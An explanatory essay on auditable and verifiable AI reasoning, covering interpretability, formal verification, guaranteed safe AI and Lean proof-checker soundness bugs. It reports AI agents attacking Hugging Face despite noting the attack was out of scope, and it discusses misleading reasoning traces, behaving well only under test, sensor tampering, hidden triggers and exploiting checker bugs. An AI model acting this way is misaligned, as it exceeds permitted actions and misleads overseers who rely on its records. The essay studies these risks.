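# Can verifiable, auditable reasoning make large AI systems robust and trustworthy?

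## What verifiable and auditable reasoning means

Verifiable, auditable reasoning is a design goal for artificial intelligence. A system that meets it records the grounds for every decision in a form that people or programs can check. The idea draws on formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves things about programs), research into how neural networks work internally, and the much older practice of auditing accounts. Some researchers argue that developers could show such a system to be safe, whereas they can only test current models. That argument depends on several words that people often use loosely, especially "verified" and "trustworthy".

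### Why a network's decisions are hard to inspect

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a type of program called a neural network. It turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to predict what text comes next. The arithmetic depends on billions of other numbers, called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one in whatever direction improves the predictions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, similarly says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers grow these systems more than they design them.

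A model's developer can print out every weight and every intermediate number, but the printout doesn't give the model's reasons in a form people can understand. Many neurons, the smallest units of the network, don't stand for a single thing, so a reader can't simply interpret them one by one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms, depending on context.

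The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. A flat sheet of paper has only two directions at right angles to each other, but one can draw three arrows on it, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for a feature. Reading one arrow then picks up some interference from the other two, which does little harm if the three features seldom occur together. If the sheet's two perpendicular edges stand for neurons, the three arrows can't all line up with them, so one neuron can respond to several features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

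### One decision, line by line

In this invented example, which is not medical advice, an assistant approves or refuses orders for a medicine on a children's ward. The assistant may approve at most 60 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. A child weighs 20 kg, and a doctor orders 1,000 mg for the day.

| Line | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The child weighs 20 kg. | The ward's record gives 20 kg. |
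| 2 | The order is for 1,000 mg per day. | The doctor's order gives 1,000 mg per day. |
| 3 | The limit is 60 × 20 = 1,200 mg per day. | The rule gives 60 mg per kg, and 60 × 20 is 1,200. |
| 4 | 1,000 is not more than 1,200. | True. |
| 5 | Approve. | The rule permits approval when line 4 holds. |

The middle column is a reasoning trace, the recorded steps that supposedly led a system to its decision, in ordinary or formal language. Researchers call a trace a chain of thought when a language model writes it in ordinary language before answering. The limit of 60 mg per kilogram is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification means showing that something meets its specification, and the right-hand column does this for a single decision. A checker can confirm lines 3 to 5 using only the rule and some arithmetic. For lines 1 and 2, the checker has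 to look outside the trace, and even then the ward's record can be wrong if the scale was inaccurate.

Verifying the whole assistant is a much bigger job than verifying one approval. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment (often called a world model) and the property to verify. Out comes a yes or a no, and a no usually arrives with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. For the dosing assistant the property would read:

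for every weight *w* in kilograms and every daily dose *d* in milligrams, if the assistant approves, then *d* ≤ 60 × *w*.

An approved order of 1,300 mg for the 20 kg child would be a counterexample. A yes has to cover every pair of *w* and *d* that the world model allows, including pairs that no doctor has ever written down. Testing can't cover them all when there are infinitely many, but formal verification can, by mathematical proof. Seshia and colleagues also use the term for searches for violations by simulation, but when people promise guarantees they mean proof. An assistant can fully satisfy the property simply by refusing every order.

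### Verifiable and auditable

In an audit, someone other than the maker judges a system from its records and behaviour. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability and accountability, with which it is often confused. Auditing is reconstructing what happened, and auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible. Accountability is the hoped-for result, a finding on whether the system complied and who was responsible if it didn't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for much the same property as auditability: authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after a run.

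A system can be verifiable without being auditable. Suppose engineers prove the dosing program correct but the program keeps no log. If a parent asks a month later why the child got 1,000 mg, nobody can say which weight the program used. Language models are more often auditable without being verifiable. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Axios, investigators later read one agent's trace, in which the agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An auditor can easily understand that reasoning, but a program that checks proofs can't verify it because it isn't written as a proof.

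An auditor's conclusions depend on what the record contains. Nian and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of checking a rule against a record: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If line 1 is removed from the dosing trace, the verdict becomes undecidable, even if the log holds thousands of other events. They say this isn't a deep result, but it means that whoever designs the log decides in advance which questions can be answered from it.

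*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single actions to the claims that organisations make. A claim is auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who or what writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The writer matters because an agent's own log can make a false claim look true. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, which looks like approval. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a server, and the server's records, which the agent does not write, show none for that email. The European Union's AI Act will require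 high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records settle which claim.

### Explanation after the fact and record by construction

Most attempts to explain a neural network begin after training, when someone applies a further method to the finished model to find out why it answered as it did. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such methods share a weakness: nothing in training made the model suitable for explanation. One popular tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect specific information in the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network used it. A probe might well find the child's weight inside a network that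 approved the 1,000 mg without using the weight.

The alternative is a system that is auditable by construction, which means it cannot decide without leaving a checkable record of its grounds. On the ward, for example, the medicine cabinet could open only for an order with lines 1 to 5 attached.

*Brain API* (2026), which describes a software layer that selects actions for AI agents under written policies, tries to measure the difference. It poses six questions that an auditor might ask and counts how many can be answered from the record alone. On average, all six could be answered from the system's purpose-built record, against two from the log of an ordinary checker that only admits or rejects one proposed action. The gap may be inflated, since the same people chose the questions and designed the record. An auditor can also confirm from the record that the system took the highest-ranked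 option among those marked as passing policy, but can't tell without the policies whether an option should have passed.

A chain of thought fits neither description neatly. The model writes it before the answer, so it isn't an explanation after the fact, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it reflects the computation behind the answer. How closely it does so is called its faithfulness, which researchers have to measure case by case.

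### Four kinds of design

The simplest design is a model that writes its reasoning in words. The dosing assistant would write its five lines as prose, and any nurse could follow them. A person or a second model then has to read the reasoning to check it, unless someone turns the rule into code. *interwhen* (2026) does this for written policies, including a shop's rule that refunds on cancelled orders go back only to the original payment source. The model extracts the refund target and the payment source from the unfinished trace and the proposed action, and a small program compares them. The comparison is exact, but it still relies on the model to extract the right values.

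In a second design, the model translates the problem and a symbolic solver, a program that applies fixed rules of logic and arithmetic, does the reasoning. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), the network handles the variety of human language, and the solver supplies deterministic steps that others can retrace. Turning an informal statement into a language that a program can check is called formalisation. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a language model converts policy documents, and questions and answers about them, into SMT-LIB, an input language for solvers. The dosing order would become *w* = 20 and *d* = 1000, and the solver would check whether *d* > 60 × *w* can also be true. It can't, so the order is within the limit. If the model had written *w* = 200 by mistake, the solver would have given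 the same answer, because it doesn't check the translation.

Some systems attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked a language model whether 474,397,531 is prime and kept asking for better evidence. The model first ran a program that tried every possible divisor, then produced a certificate. The certificate lists the prime factors of the number minus one (2, 3, 5 and 251) and a number *a*, called a witness. If *N* is the number being tested, *a* to the power *N* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *N*, but leaves a different remainder if the exponent is first divided by any one of those four factors. Only a prime *N* has such a witness. Finding a witness can be hard, but checking one takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In the last round, the model wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language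 for formal proofs. Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of how the model came up with the steps.

The fourth design changes the network itself so that some of its parts are readable. In a concept bottleneck, the network must first score its input on concepts that people have named, then compute the answer from those scores. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this often reduces accuracy, because the bottleneck can discard information that the listed concepts don't cover. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model of about eight billion weights trained with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Its score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. By the developers' own figures, it comes within roughly 10% of the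 average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They don't claim that the whole model is readable, and they concede that a label can be incomplete. For example, a part called "sports" might also carry information about gender. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead describes networks trained with most of their weights at zero. In these networks, the part needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network of similar quality.

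### Robust, trusted and trustworthy

A system is robust if it continues to behave acceptably when parts fail, when someone attacks it, or when it meets situations that differ from those its makers trained, tested or verified it for. Researchers call this last case distribution shift. Seshia and colleagues mention changes to an input that a person might not notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A correct trace for one child's order is not evidence of robustness, because robustness concerns the orders nobody has seen yet.

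Trustworthiness means deserving trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes from having it. Trust is an attitude that pollsters can measure. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures don't show which doctor or journalist is honest. People entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. More trust is therefore the wrong aim, and O'Neill calls it misconceived in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she argues that an audit is useful only when it can "support and reveal trustworthiness and untrustworthiness", so that people have grounds for giving or refusing their trust.

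She has people and institutions in mind, and she looks for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Reliability and competence apply fairly easily to a dosing assistant. It's less clear what would count as honesty or motivation in software, or whether one should look for them in its makers.

O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust. A parent with a proof that no approved order exceeds 60 mg per kilogram doesn't need to trust the assistant on that point, but still has to trust the ward's scale, whoever set the limit, and the program that checked the proof.

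## The argument that auditable reasoning makes a system trustworthy

Advocates of auditable reasoning hope to move trust from a network with billions of weights to a few things that people can examine: a small checker, a written specification and some stated assumptions about the world. Researchers in several fields have each supplied part of the argument, but no single author sets out all of it. In its strongest form, it has six premises.

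1. Checking: something simpler and more reliable than the system can check each step of its reasoning.
2. Record: the reasoning that passes the check governs the decision.
3. Audit: auditors can use the record, and someone corrects the faults they find.
4. Values: the specification states what people want.
5. World: the assumptions about the world hold wherever the system is in use.
6. Scale: developers can build such systems at the size and capability of leading AI.

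According to the argument, if all six premises hold, developers can build leading AI systems that deserve trust. The checking and record premises together imply that every decision follows from its stated grounds under the specification. The values premise makes that specification worth following, and the world premise means that what holds on paper also holds in the hospital ward. The audit premise deals with any remaining failures. The scale premise extends all this from small programs to the systems that worry people most.

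### What goes wrong without each premise

The dosing assistant, which has a limit of 60 mg per kilogram, can fail in a different way for each missing premise. Suppose its trace gives 60 × 20 as 2,100 and it approves 2,000 mg. A pocket calculator would reveal the mistake, but if the only checker is a second language model that makes the same error, the checking premise fails.

The record premise fails if the written reasoning is flawless but something else determines what the system does. The assistant might refuse a junior doctor's order because of her rank and write down a plausible medical reason. Or it might write reasoning that is about a 1,000 mg dose while the instruction sent to the medicine cabinet is for 2,000 mg.

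An audit can fail even when the record is perfect. There may be nobody with time to read 40,000 entries, or a pharmacist may read them and report a mistake that nobody fixes, and then see it again a month later.

When the values or world premise fails, the error is outside the trace. A limit that suits most children may harm one with liver disease, and the assistant will follow the rule and approve her dose. If the scale shows 20 kg for a child who weighs 15 kg, the assistant will approve 1,000 mg even though the true limit is 900 mg. Rechecking the steps won't reveal either mistake, because every step is correct.

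Without scale, even an excellent dosing assistant may not matter much. The hospital may prefer a general-purpose chatbot that also reads case notes and talks to parents, even though nobody can produce a comparable record for it.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

The checking premise has the longest history. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it back to al-Khwarizmi, whose medieval book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user usually can't tell whether a bug has made *y* wrong. A certifying program also returns a witness *w*, such as the certificate that 474,397,531 is prime. A separate checker accepts the output only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

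Suppose a pharmacist wants to divide medicines between two shelves so that no two on the same shelf react with each other. McConnell and colleagues discuss this problem abstractly, as points joined by lines. If a program answers that a division exists, the witness is the division itself, and anyone can check it pair by pair. A "no" is harder to believe, since there may be millions of possible divisions. The witness for a "no" is a ring of an odd number of medicines in which each reacts with the next. With three medicines, if A goes on the top shelf, B must go on the bottom and C on the top, but C reacts with A.

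The pharmacist needs to see why the ring proves the case impossible, but she doesn't need to know how the program found it or that every impossible case contains one. McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding as important as having a simple checker. She can then trust the answer even if the program is too complicated for anyone to prove correct. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has yet found a suitable witness, and each answer needs its own.

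Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied a similar division of labour to programs from strangers, and a year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out more of the theory. A digital signature can establish who wrote a program, but even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Necula instead makes the author do the hard work:

1. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
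2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it keeps to the policy.
3. The receiving computer goes through the program's instructions and derives a logical formula from them. If the formula is true, the program keeps to the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the author's proof really proves this formula.
5. The program runs, as often as the owner likes, without further checks.

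Step 3 secures the record premise. The computer derives the formula from the code it is about to run, so a proof about some other program is no use. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves a program that still follows the policy. The owner has to trust only the checking software and the policy, and Necula estimates that a basic proof checker would take a couple of pages of code. The guarantee didn't slow programs down, and his network filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in a standard interpreted language. But he doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that generate the proof while they translate the code.

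In both techniques the producer can remain a black box. A witness doesn't have to describe how the program reached its answer, which might have been a lucky guess. The record premise can therefore be satisfied in two different ways. A gate lets nothing take effect without a valid certificate, whatever produced it. A faithful record contains the steps that led to the decision. A gate is enough to enforce the 60 mg limit, but it won't reveal why the assistant refused the junior doctor's order, because the rule permits any refusal.

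### Supervising the steps

When a decision affects someone's liberty or health, people often want to know the reasons for it. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should make such decisions with models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She pointed out that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary.

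*The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, makes a related case about how to build and train systems. It contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process. A developer who supervises outcomes scores the final result and adjusts every part of the system to raise the score. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi this way, has a "dynamics network" that looks like a model of the game but need not represent it in a form a person could follow, because training tunes all the parts together to win.

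A developer who supervises process divides the task into steps that make sense separately and judges whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might search for studies, discard those with dissimilar patients or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no long series of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

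Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. For some important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine decades from now, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. A capable enough system may also find it easier to raise its outcome score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what its developers wanted. Developers may avoid this if they understand the role of every part of the system and have good reason to think that each part fulfils its role. Stuhlmüller and Byun call the approach "safety by construction". It is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

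They are least confident in the scale premise. They concede that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system end to end, and that doing so soon destroys the separate meaning of the parts. Computer vision and language processing both replaced their early, more structured systems because end-to-end training worked much better.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program's steps or outputs leaves open what happens to the child. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to close that gap. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Sanjit Seshia, whose account of verification has the same three ingredients of system, environment and property. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on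 three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is right

Under the definition, the specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the range of what can happen.

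The dosing assistant illustrates why the world model matters. If *w* is the recorded weight in kilograms, the rule that an approved dose never exceeds 60 × *w* mg covers only the program's input and output, but the safe dose depends on the child's real weight. Suppose the ward's scale never reads more than 5% too high, which is already a small world model. An assistant that approves up to 60 mg per recorded kilogram could then allow 63 mg per real kilogram, so it fails verification against a limit of 60 mg per real kilogram. One that stops at 57 mg per recorded kilogram passes, because 57 × 1.05 is 59.85. For a child recorded at 20 kg, this lowers the maximum dose from 1,200 to 1,140 mg, which still allows the order of 1,000 mg.

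The model must also include the doctor, but it can allow her to order any dose instead of predicting her choice. The verifier then has to show that the assistant is safe for every dose. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this method, called nondeterminism, for human behaviour in general, because they doubt anyone can build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable.

In their formal definition, a guaranteed safe system consists of four things, written ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩:

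- The policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far.
- The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It can return several distributions because people sometimes don't know the odds.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. For the ward, this could be the probability of an overdose within a year.
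- The verifier *V* calculates or estimates that number, and may give a range.

The system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies within a permitted set. For example, a hospital might permit anything below 0.001, so a verifier's range of 0 to 0.0002 would qualify.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows. If that is out of reach, the verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or produce an estimate that approaches the right value the longer it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. They consider only the top three levels strong. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it hasn't covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof. The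 definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser than these three levels, since it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited running time.

Even a perfect proof is only as certain as its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof should meet its specification over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose the scale is off by more than 5% on at most one order in 10,000. The chance of no overdose in 1,000 orders is then at least 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

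The definition does not require people to understand the AI itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if the network remains uninterpretable. Their design satisfies the record premise with a gate, so in this respect it is closer to Necula's than to Rudin's or Ought's. They also suggest monitors to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup system. A backup is useful because switching off is not always safe, as with a self-driving car in traffic.

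### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing finds real faults, but they object to treating the absence of known faults as a guarantee. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard for a tester to find. Once a system is in use, some people will look for inputs that break it, and they may be better at this than the testers were.

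Even a long run of good results is a reliable guide to future performance only if conditions stay the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a test driver stepping in, yet fail more than once in the next million because human drivers have got used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues think that test results alone can hardly rule this out, since they come from the very situations in which such a system would behave well.

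Proponents also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This example supports theory in general more than it supports proofs, since few bridges have a machine-checked proof of safety. Better materials and inspection may also have contributed to the improvement.

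One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to want a world model even where no proof is possible. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because auditors need a model they can read, and the AI's own model might be unreadable to people.

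Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to apply these ideas. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when they balance an electricity grid. A year later Dalrymple, then the programme's director, changed its course. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI had improved so quickly that broadening the mathematical tools made more sense than investing in specialised AI systems that could use them.

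In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also warns that anyone who accepts another organisation's proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

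### Four conclusions of rising strength

People who call auditable reasoning trustworthy may have any of four conclusions in mind, and these don't all need the same premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Auditors find errors more easily | Audit, with checking and record at least in part |
| Investigators can assign responsibility | Checking, record and audit |
| Developers can guarantee a stated property | Checking, record and world |
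| The system as a whole deserves trust | Checking, record, audit, values and world |

Each conclusion also needs the scale premise when someone applies it to leading AI rather than to a small program.

Finding errors requires the least from a trace. Even a trace that reflects the real computation only some of the time will expose some mistakes if somebody reads it. Assigning responsibility requires a record that is complete and safe from alteration, but it is possible even when the specification is bad and the assumptions are false. If the limit was wrong for a child with liver disease, investigators can use the record to find whoever set it. If the scale was faulty, they can ask who should have calibrated it.

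A guarantee can be true without an auditor, but outsiders need an auditor or a checker of their own to have grounds for believing it. It doesn't depend on the values premise, because developers can guarantee a useless or harmful property as rigorously as a good one. How much it depends on the world premise varies with the property. Guaranteeing a limit per recorded kilogram requires little more than working hardware, whereas guaranteeing a limit per real kilogram also requires a reliable scale. The conclusions therefore don't build on one another in sequence, since developers can guarantee a property of a program that keeps no log, even though investigators can't then assign responsibility.

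A guarantee that a system has one property does not justify trust in the whole system. Byron Cook, a vice-president at Amazon, says in Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* that combining neural networks with formal reasoning is "the only way" to deliver the trust that customers want. Amazon sells a product of this type. One of his examples is a proof that a bank's AI agents will not pass information between its consumer and investment wings. That guarantee is valuable, but the same agents could still give terrible investment advice. Cook also names three large obstacles: turning rules into formal specifications, getting people to agree on what the rules mean, and finding proofs for large problems.

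The conclusion that the whole system is trustworthy is the only one that needs every premise, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six hold. Even if they all hold, the values premise has to cover usefulness as well as safety, or an assistant that refuses every order would count as trustworthy.

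## What a machine-checked derivation establishes

Proof assistants are programs that mathematicians and engineers use to write and check formal proofs. They offer the best test so far of whether checking can justify trust in reasoning from an untrusted source, because they should be able to do this if anything can. During 2026, AI systems wrote long proofs that proof assistants accepted, and also helped people find several ways to make these programs accept invalid proofs.

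### How a proof checker works

A language model wrote out its argument that 474,397,531 is prime in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A much shorter Lean proof shows how the checking works. In it, P stands for "the order is within the limit", Q for "the assistant may approve the order" and R for "the medicine cabinet may open".

```
theorem cabinet (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P) (h2 : P → Q) (h3 : Q → R) : R :=
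  h3 (h2 h1)
```

The first two lines are the statement. They name three assumptions (h1 is that P holds, h2 that P implies Q, and h3 that Q implies R) and then give the conclusion, R. The last line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "P → Q" as a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q, so the checker can work from the inside out:

1. By assumption, h1 is a proof of P.
2. The function h2 needs a proof of P. It gets one, so "h2 h1" is a proof of Q.
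3. The function h3 needs a proof of Q. It gets one, so the whole line is a proof of R.
4. The theorem claims R, so the checker accepts the proof.

If someone writes "h3 h1" instead, the checker rejects it, because h3 needs a proof of Q and h1 is a proof of P. Programmers call this type checking, which means confirming that each term has the type its position requires. A proof of a hard theorem may contain millions of such steps, but each is a mechanical comparison that requires no knowledge of cabinets or medicine.

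Lean's kernel makes these comparisons, and most of the rest of Lean helps people find proofs. In the dosing example, the assistant stops at 57 mg per recorded kilogram because the scale may read up to 5% too high. If *d* is the dose, *r* the recorded weight and *w* the real weight, a user can give Lean the assumptions *d* ≤ 57*r* and 20*r* ≤ 21*w*, and have one of its arithmetic tools prove that *d* ≤ 60*w*. The tool has to find a chain such as 20*d* ≤ 1140*r* ≤ 1197*w* ≤ 1200*w* and write out the steps for the kernel.

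If the tool has a bug and writes a bad step, the kernel rejects the proof. The user loses some time but doesn't end up with a false theorem. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a bug, since fixed, made one automated tool produce a proof that the kernel rejected. A language model or a stranger can write the proof instead, because the kernel rechecks every step and doesn't rely on the author's claims. As with Necula's checker for programs from strangers, it helps if the kernel is small, because people can then read all of it and others can write a second one from scratch.

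### What has to be right

A proof checker is sound if every statement it accepts follows from the assumptions and axioms by the rules of its logic. A checker that sometimes rejects a valid proof is inconvenient, but it can still be sound. People who look for soundness faults usually try to get the checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from False, so someone who succeeds can then prove any statement and its negation.

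Soundness depends on the program as well as on the logic, since a programmer can implement perfectly good rules badly. The trusted base of a Lean theorem, meaning everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that nobody has verified, includes at least these:

- **The axioms.** These are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. Anyone can add another, and one that contradicts the rest makes everything provable. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to audit.
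- **The kernel.** It must apply the rules correctly to every input, including inputs that someone has designed to confuse it.
- **The statement.** The kernel checks the theorem as written, whatever its author meant.
- **The compiler and the runtime.** The compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime manages memory while they run.
- **The hardware.** A faulty memory chip could, in principle, turn a rejection into an acceptance.

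A fault outside the kernel can be enough to make Lean accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny "proof" that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accepted, although the real proof is enormous and took mathematicians more than 350 years to find. The fake proof exploits a function that extracts parts of text strings. According to Lean's release notes, the function's mathematical definition did not match its compiled code. If a proof may rely on the result of running compiled code, such a mismatch can be used to prove something false. According to the same notes, Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

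### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation that he had produced with AI help. Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, though the copy used was a week old. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the failure in a post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

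The fault was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types. A "phantom" parameter of a type is one that the definition names but doesn't use in its contents. When a type contains itself inside another type, as when a folder contains a list of folders, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the nesting. Phantom parameters dropped out of that auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what was supplied for them. This is like accepting a step in the cabinet proof that requires a proof of Q without checking what was given as that proof. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code makes this check. The "disproof" bypassed that part by sending its definition directly to the kernel.

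On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to Lean's notes for that release, the bug could have been used to prove any theorem. It worked even against comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

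Nanoda did check the slot that the official kernel ignored, but it had an unrelated bug. In expressions that extract one field from a larger structure, it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The proof put such an expression in that slot. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

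On 22 July, just before the Collatz case, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes, attackers had to run their own program inside the same process as the kernel to use the bug, so it gave them little that they didn't already have. The August release lists twelve kernel repairs and safeguards, including the two from July. Five of them fix known soundness faults, two of which affected comparator users.

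In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of False. One exploited how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. To save time, the kernel stored earlier answers, and if it had confirmed that A equals B and that B equals C, it concluded that A equals C without testing this. But the test can miss some equalities, so the kernel's answer could depend on which comparisons it had already made, and a carefully built input could take advantage of that. Another route exploited the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, corrupt the object and derive False. The developers closed these routes and also added checks on some of the rules that the kernel generates for new types.

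All three September faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to a mathematician checking her own honest work in Lean. They are a bigger problem for the argument for auditable AI, which was attractive because it allowed the proof to come from a black box. Developers who reward a model for every accepted proof may also unintentionally train it to exploit a kernel bug.

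### Several kernels instead of one

Other proof assistants have had bugs too, so Lean's bugs are not a sign of unusual carelessness. De Moura has also described seven bugs that people found, with AI help, in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

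De Moura's remedy is to check important proofs with several independent kernels. Slides from Lean in June 2026 list four such kernels, written in three programming languages, and a public site where anyone can submit another. The reasoning is that a disagreement between two kernels about a proof reveals a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

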